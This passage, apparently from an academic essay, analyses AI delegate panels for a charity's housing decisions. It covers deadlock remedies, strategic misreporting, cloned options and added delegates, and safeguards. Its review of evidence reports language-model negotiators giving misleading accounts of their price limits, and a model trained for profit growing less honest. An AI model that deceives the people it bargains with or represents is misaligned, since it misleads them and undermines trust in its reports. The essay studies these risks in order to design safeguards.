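| Round limit | Discussion ends and the fallback applies | Whoever prefers the fallback |
| Chair's casting vote | A if the housing office is in the chair, C if the tenants' association is | The chair, and whoever appoints the chair |
| Lottery between tied options | A and C each have an even chance | Whichever side the chair would have voted against |
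| Supermajority of four | B has only three votes against C, so C stays | Any two delegates that like current practice |
| Priority rule | The highest-ranked party gets its way | That party, and whoever wrote the ranking |
| Doing nothing | The flats stay empty | Parties that can afford to wait |
| Referral to a human | A manager decides | Whoever the manager already favours |

A round limit prevents endless discussion but doesn't by itself resolve the disagreement. A delegate that prefers the fallback and knows when the limit falls can get it by objecting until then. A chair's casting vote is quick, but it only breaks ties and can't overcome a veto. It also gives one party a second vote on the closest questions.

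Requiring a supermajority can prevent cycles. In a cycle of three options, a delegate with a consistent ranking can belong to at most two of the three majorities, so the majorities contain, on average, at most two-thirds of the delegates. If one option needs more than two-thirds to defeat another, such a cycle is impossible. However, this rule also keeps current practice in place unless more than two-thirds of delegates prefer a particular alternative.

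Priority rules, such as those Jiminy applies as its last step, are easiest to defend when the parties accept the ranking before they know which case it will decide. Someone also has to set the odds of a lottery between options, and a lottery is likewise easiest to defend when the parties accept those odds before they know the case.

Under C, the current practice, the charity still houses people. If it does nothing, nobody moves in, and the prospect of empty flats gives all five delegates a reason to accept B. But the delay harms people who need housing, such as a family sleeping in a car, rather than the delegates or the tenants' association's members, most of whom have homes.

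Referral gives the decision to someone who can be held responsible for it. Cooper and Velásquez would refer only the objections that the moderator can't resolve, which keeps the number of cases manageable. The manager could still approve whatever the charity did last time, so the referral should list the remaining options, who objects to each and what will happen if the manager doesn't reply.

For the flats, a majority vote between B and current practice, with a manager to confirm the result, seems fairer than unanimity. B wins three to two, and the two losing delegates still score it 7 and 6. If the majority had preferred an option that one party scored 0, the manager would have good reason to reconsider the result.

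### Urgent and irreversible decisions

If a hospital panel is still debating when a patient urgently needs a ventilator, the patient goes without one. Such a panel needs a deadline and a default decision that the hospital chose before anyone knew which patient it would favour. A human on duty should be able to override the default, but it must take effect even if that person is unavailable.

An irreversible choice that can wait calls for the opposite approach. The charity could reasonably require four votes out of five to sell its building, and keep the building if the vote failed. That rule favours current practice, but it also leaves the charity free to sell later. Requiring four votes to change the allocation rule is harder to justify, because the charity could reverse the change the following year.

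Some decisions are both urgent and irreversible. Giving the last ventilator to one patient may be fatal for another, but waiting may also be fatal, so there is no cautious option. In other cases, a temporary step can meet the urgent need without making the decision final. The charity could let a flat for six months to a household in urgent need while the panel continued deliberating. It would have to be honest about whether it would ever ask that household to leave, because if it wouldn't, the temporary let would in effect be the final decision.

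### Reporting the disagreement

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't require a verdict, so they avoid most of these remedies. Their system, KITA AI, treats the delegates' failure to converge as a "first-class explainable output". If the debate can't resolve a disagreement, the system describes it and assesses each position, for example against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Sela goes further and calls convergence a failure in policy deliberation, because the purpose is to find out where different perspectives lead.

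This is a good answer to a panel that hides conflict to produce a recommendation. Learning that three delegates prefer B to C, and that the families object because they have already waited for years, helps a manager more than the word "deadlock" does. But Sela's claim seems too strong, because a disagreement based on a misunderstanding ought to end.

The main objection is that someone must still decide who gets the vacant flats, and a report on the disagreement doesn't settle that. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues can reply that their tool supports policymakers, who remain responsible for deciding. That reply works only if a policymaker does decide. If the manager files the report and does nothing more, the next flat goes to whoever has waited longest. The families and the tenants' association then get their way, and the manager never gives the caseworkers a reason. The report should therefore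 name who must decide, by what date, and which policy will apply if they don't.

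## Manipulation

Manipulation means changing a panel's outcome by misreporting, by persuasion that doesn't rest on reasons, or by controlling the roster, the options or the procedure. Legitimate persuasion gives the other delegates a reason they can check, as when the housing office produces the lottery rules and the tenants' association drops a mistaken objection. Hard bargaining gives no such reason, but it doesn't deceive anyone. For example, when current practice is the fallback, the families' delegate may openly refuse a lottery simply because the families do better without a deal.

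Threats are a borderline case. Suppose the flats stay empty if the delegates can't agree, and the families' delegate announces that it will block everything except C. If it carried out the threat, the families would lose an option they score 7, so if it doesn't mean the threat, it is lying about what it would accept. If its software commits it to the threat in advance and it shows the other delegates the code, it is telling the truth. This still seems closer to manipulation, because the delegate has changed what happens after a disagreement, which was the charity's decision. But a trade union that binds itself to strike does something similar, and most people would call that bargaining.

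### Who can manipulate a panel

| Who acts | What they can change | Example on the housing panel |
|---|---|---|
| A delegate | Its own ranking and statements | The caseworkers' delegate ranks the lottery last, although the caseworkers prefer it to C |
| The party that briefs the delegate | What the delegate believes the party wants | The caseworkers give their delegate that false ranking |
| The designer | The roster, weights, options, tie-breaks and fallback | The designer adds a second version of option A |
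| The moderator or summariser | What the other delegates read | A summary reduces the families' objection to "some concern about timing" |
| An outsider | The information the panel relies on | A landlord supplies false figures about vacant homes nearby |

One persuasive or dishonest delegate can shift a whole group. Wan and colleagues found that a single malicious agent could add misinformation to the facts the agents shared.

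Some of these changes can happen without bad intentions. Zohny replaced two of ADEPT's delegates as an experiment, but a hospital manager who disliked the first panel's reasoning could make the same replacement. A safeguard has to work in both cases, although intent matters when assigning blame.

### A false ranking

With honest rankings, B wins the Borda count. The caseworkers' delegate can change that by ranking the options A, C, B instead of A, B, C.

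| Rankings submitted | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Caseworkers falsely rank B last | 5 | 5 | 5 | A, if ties go to the first option listed |
| Caseworkers and health service falsely rank B last | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |
| Caseworkers falsely rank B last, families falsely rank B first | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |

By lying, the caseworkers move a point from B to C. The three options then tie, A wins on the tie-break, and the caseworkers get an outcome they score at 10 instead of one they score at 6. If the health service tries the same thing, both parties end up with C, the option they like least.

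The families' delegate can undo the effect of the caseworkers' lie by pretending that B is its first choice. The panel then reaches the result that honest rankings would have produced, but anyone who reads the ballots will be misled about what both parties prefer.

Whether the lie helps the caseworkers also depends on how the panel breaks ties. If it chose among tied options at random, their expected score from the three-way tie would be (10 + 6 + 0)/3, or about 5.3, which is less than the 6 they get by being honest.

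### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better tie-break removes this particular temptation, but no ordinary voting rule removes them all. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem applies to a rule that meets four conditions:

- Delegates may submit any ranking of the options.
- The rule always picks exactly one winner and doesn't use chance.
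- At least three options can win, each under some set of rankings.
- No single delegate always gets its first choice.

Under any such rule, at least one set of rankings lets some delegate get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

Instant runoff, for example, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes each of those votes to the voter's next choice. With honest rankings, it eliminates B, the housing office's vote passes to A, and A wins three to two. If the families' delegate falsely ranks B first, the rule eliminates C instead, the tenants' vote passes to B, and B wins three to two. The families get an option they score 7 instead of one they score 0. B would also beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote, so manipulation doesn't always make the result worse.

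Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, so replacing rankings with scores doesn't prevent manipulation. If the caseworkers and the health service both report 0 for B instead of 6, B's total falls from 35 to 23 and A wins with 25, although the same joint lie backfires under the Borda count.

A panel can avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of the theorem's conditions. For example, it could draw a delegate at random and adopt that delegate's first choice. Nobody could gain by lying, but B would have only a 20 per cent chance of being chosen, even though every delegate would rather have B for certain than take the draw.

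A panel can also avoid manipulation by relying on a pattern in the delegates' preferences. On the housing panel, the lottery sits between need and waiting time, and nobody ranks it last. The panel could line up the first choices as A, A, B, C, C and take the middle one, which is B, the lottery. By choosing A, the caseworkers already pull the middle as far towards A as they can, and claiming to prefer C would only push it towards C. But this protection fails if a delegate thinks the lottery is the worst option. Caseworkers who preferred C to B could then claim C as their first choice and get it.

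The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise, or whether a delegate would notice them.

### Lying to one's own delegate

A designer could forbid the caseworkers' delegate to submit a false ranking, but the caseworkers could then lie to the delegate. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when this pays. The most a party can gain by misdescribing its preferences to its own delegate is

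W = max U(m) − U(π(θ)).

Here θ is what the party really wants, π(θ) is what the delegate does when it has this information, and U is the party's expected payoff. The maximum is over every action m that the party could get the delegate to take by describing itself, truthfully or not.

Suppose the caseworkers know the other rankings and their delegate submits whatever ranking they give it. The best result they can get is A, worth 10, while an honest ranking gets them B, worth 6. W is therefore 4, and they gain by lying. If the delegate instead takes their true ranking and submits the false one for them, W is 0, and they have no reason to mislead it. W is also 0 for a delegate that does the same thing whatever its party wants, but as Dube notes, such a delegate is useless.

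This creates a dilemma for the designer. A party has no reason to lie to a delegate that will manipulate the vote on its behalf, but it does have a reason to lie to one that votes honestly. The party's lie is harder to detect than the delegate's manipulation, because the delegate's ballot matches its instructions.

A false brief can make a delegate more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' model, the AI's general expectation about people pulls a delegate away from its party's preference. If the expectation is 5 and the party's stated preference has a weight of 0.6, someone who wants 8 gets a delegate that takes position 6.8. If they claim to want 10, the delegate takes position 8. Chen and colleagues allow people to withhold information but not to lie, so they don't analyse this case. The example suggests that parties will exaggerate to a delegate they think is too moderate, and that doing so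 will sometimes be justified.

### Adding an option

Someone who controls the list of options can change a Borda result without anyone lying. Suppose the designer adds A′, which also puts greatest need first but reassesses households twice a year instead of once. Every delegate ranks it directly below A.

| Delegate | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | A, A′, B, C | 3 | 1 |
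| Health service | A, A′, B, C | 3 | 1 |
| Families long on the list | C, B, A, A′ | 1 | 2 |
| Tenants' association | C, B, A, A′ | 1 | 2 |
| Housing office | B, A, A′, C | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 9 |

A now beats B by 10 to 9, although no delegate has changed its view of either. The two delegates that prefer A to B rank A′ between the two options, which widens A's lead by a point on each of their ballots. The other three rank A′ below both options, which adds a point to both A and B on each of theirs.

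*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that, under the Borda count, enough copies of a losing option will reverse the result as long as at least one voter prefers that option to the winner. Two copies of C, ranked in the same way, would make C the winner with 14 points, ahead of B with 12 and A with 11. The housing office could respond to A′ by proposing a B′, which would put B back in front by 14 to 12. A panel that uses the Borda count and lets anyone add options may end up with a very long list.

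Under plurality voting, copies hurt the option they resemble. In one of the paper's examples, 62 voters prefer *a* to *b* and 38 prefer *b* to *a*. Adding a copy of *a* can split the 62 votes so that *b* wins with 38.

Some rules resist this because they are independent of clones, which means that adding near-identical options can't affect whether the winner comes from that group or from outside it. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) lists single transferable vote (the same as instant runoff when there is one winner), the Schulze rule, and a modified form of ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories from largest to smallest and skips any that would create a cycle. Under the Schulze rule, B wins with or without A′, because it still beats every other option by three votes to two.

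This protection is weaker than it sounds, because real options are rarely exact copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that it can fail for even slightly imperfect copies under any rule that follows the majority when there are two options, including instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule. This is a worst-case result, and an imperfect copy won't usually change the winner. An imperfect copy may also be a real improvement. If A′ reserved a few flats for a lottery and the housing office came to prefer it to B, A′ would deserve to win.

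### Adding a delegate

Suppose the designer keeps the same three options but adds two copies of the caseworkers' delegate, perhaps one for each of two new districts. Each copy gives A 2 points and B 1, so A beats B by 9 to 8.

Switching to a clone-resistant rule doesn't help. A now has four of the seven first choices, and instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule all elect an option that a majority ranks first. Independence of clones only concerns duplicate options, and a voting rule should respond when more voters support something. The copies also can't be identified from the ballots, because the caseworkers and the health service already submit identical rankings even though they are different parties with different reasons.

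The remedy is to set each stakeholder's weight before counting its agents. The caseworkers' three delegates would then have a third of a vote each, and the totals would return to 5, 6 and 4. Somebody still has to decide what counts as one stakeholder, since caseworkers in three districts with very different housing shortages might reasonably ask for three votes.

### Whether language models misreport

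There is little direct evidence on strategic voting by language models. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) found no peer-reviewed measurements of how often language models that can see everyone else's ballots find a false ballot that would get them a better result. They built a test with 600 small elections. In half of them, a voter could get a better result by lying. They haven't reported results for any language model.

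Their baselines are still useful. When a voter could gain by lying, a randomly chosen ballot succeeds 13 per cent of the time under the Borda count and 30 per cent under instant runoff. But how easily a voting rule can be manipulated depends less on how many lies would work than on whether a voter can work out which ones. They cite experiments by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily and instant runoff only with difficulty.

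Better evidence comes from matching, where each participant ranks possible partners and a procedure pairs them up. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side, such as parents and nurseries, where the agents knew everyone's preferences. Under one procedure, deferred acceptance, the side that makes the proposals can't gain by lying, yet only 45 to 55 per cent of people in an earlier experiment reported truthfully. The models did so substantially more often. They were also more truthful than people under a variant where lying can sometimes help.

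The models still misreported in some cases where it couldn't help them. Another procedure, top trading cycles, also gives proposers no reason to lie. If they all report honestly, the result is always efficient, meaning no proposer could do better without another doing worse. In some of the labour-market tests, fewer than half of the results were efficient, so at least one agent must have misreported in most of those runs. This looks more like confusion than strategy, and running GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning may have contributed.

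The evidence from bargaining is less reassuring. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B haggled with copies of themselves over goods such as rice and soap. In some bargains, only one side knew the other's price limit. GPT-5.2 rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 4 meant fully helpful even against its own interest. The averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3.

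The dishonesty didn't lead to better results. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still captured 58 to 70 per cent of the available gain, apparently because informed agents moved towards the other side's opening offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in model negotiators, which identified the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals.

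These agents were told to haggle, and people expect bluffing in haggling, so a delegate that explains why long waits matter may be more honest. But weak bargaining skills are poor protection, because training can improve them. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, it got better prices but became less honest, by about 0.35 points as a buyer and up to 0.72 as a seller, even though the reward did not refer to deception. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer. Training delegates to win for their parties would probably have a similar effect.

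Models also make mistakes that hurt their own side. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 that contains a false claim about cost. It also reports that, in 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have left it worse off. Ordinary software checks blocked all 13 attempts. A housing panel could use the same kind of check to stop a delegate from accepting less than its party's fallback.

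### Making honesty pay

A designer can try to remove the reason for lying instead of catching lies. The problem arises even before a panel meets, because people's ratings help to train the models. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing methods for combining such ratings largely assume raters are truthful. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which no rater can gain by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. A relaxed version allows a small gain of at most ε.

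Another approach, peer prediction, scores each report by comparing it with other people's reports, so it needs no answer key. That makes it attractive for moral questions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honest reports earn the best scores if all participants start with the same expectations, or if the pool is large and diverse.

A panel of five is a small pool, and its delegates are designed to start with different expectations. More importantly, the proof assumes that participants care about their scores. The caseworkers care about who gets the flats, and a good honesty score won't make up for losing option A. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a version of peer comparison that rewards an answer only when it matches a peer's. When all the answers in a group agree, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.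 On a stakeholder panel, where the families and the caseworkers ought to disagree, rewarding matches would also encourage false agreement.

### Safeguards and their costs

Sealed ballots keep every ranking secret until all the delegates have submitted theirs, so the caseworkers cannot see whether the health service has ranked honestly. Their own false ranking works only if it has. Let p be the probability that the health service also ranks B last. Honesty then gives the caseworkers an expected score of 6(1 − p) + 10p, because the health service's lie alone is enough to elect A. Lying gives them 10(1 − p), which is higher only if p is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Two delegates running on the same model may well both decide to lie.

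Sealing the ballots has less effect on a panel that meets every month, because the parties soon learn one another's preferences. It also prevents delegates from adjusting their positions to reach a compromise. And the charity has to publish the ballots afterwards so that the families can check how their delegate voted.

A fixed list of options stops anyone from adding A′ after seeing how the vote might go. It also rules out good late ideas, such as keeping C for people already on the list and using the lottery for newcomers. A reasonable compromise is to accept proposals until a deadline set before the delegates submit rankings, and to use a clone-resistant rule. The choice of rule still matters, because with honest rankings instant runoff elects A and the Schulze rule elects B.

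Publishing the roster probably gives the most protection for the effort involved, because extra delegates can defeat every voting rule discussed here. Before the panel meets, the charity should publish each delegate's weight, the model it runs on and the party behind it. The tenants could then object to three caseworkers' delegates before the vote. Publishing persona prompts as well would let the families correct theirs, but it would also show the other side which concessions a delegate is allowed to make. Publishing all this would still not settle who deserves a seat.

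Independent summaries guard against a biased moderator. Two models could summarise the original statements separately, and a caseworker could examine any objection that appears in only one. This takes more computing time and part of the caseworker's afternoon. The comparison won't catch a point that both models omit, and a busy charity may stop checking after a few meetings where the summaries match.

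Using several models for the delegates makes it less likely that one misleading argument will sway them all, but as Sela's experiment showed, it can also create disagreements unrelated to the parties' values. It also gives the designer another way to influence the outcome. If the caseworkers' delegate runs on a much more capable model than the families' delegate, the caseworkers have an advantage that doesn't appear in the parties' weights. Every party should at least be able to see which model its delegate runs on.

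None of these measures detects a delegate that misrepresents its own party, which is the main reason to let the people themselves appeal. The 60 people in the long-waiting families could read what their delegate claimed on their behalf, withdraw a concession they never agreed to, and challenge a false statement about their homes.

Appeals favour people who have time to write them. A tenants' association with 300 members can write a good appeal more easily than a family sleeping in a car. If current practice continues during the appeal, the people who support that practice gain from every week of delay. The charity could limit this by setting a short deadline, letting households in urgent need move in during the appeal, and offering people help with their appeals from someone outside the panel.
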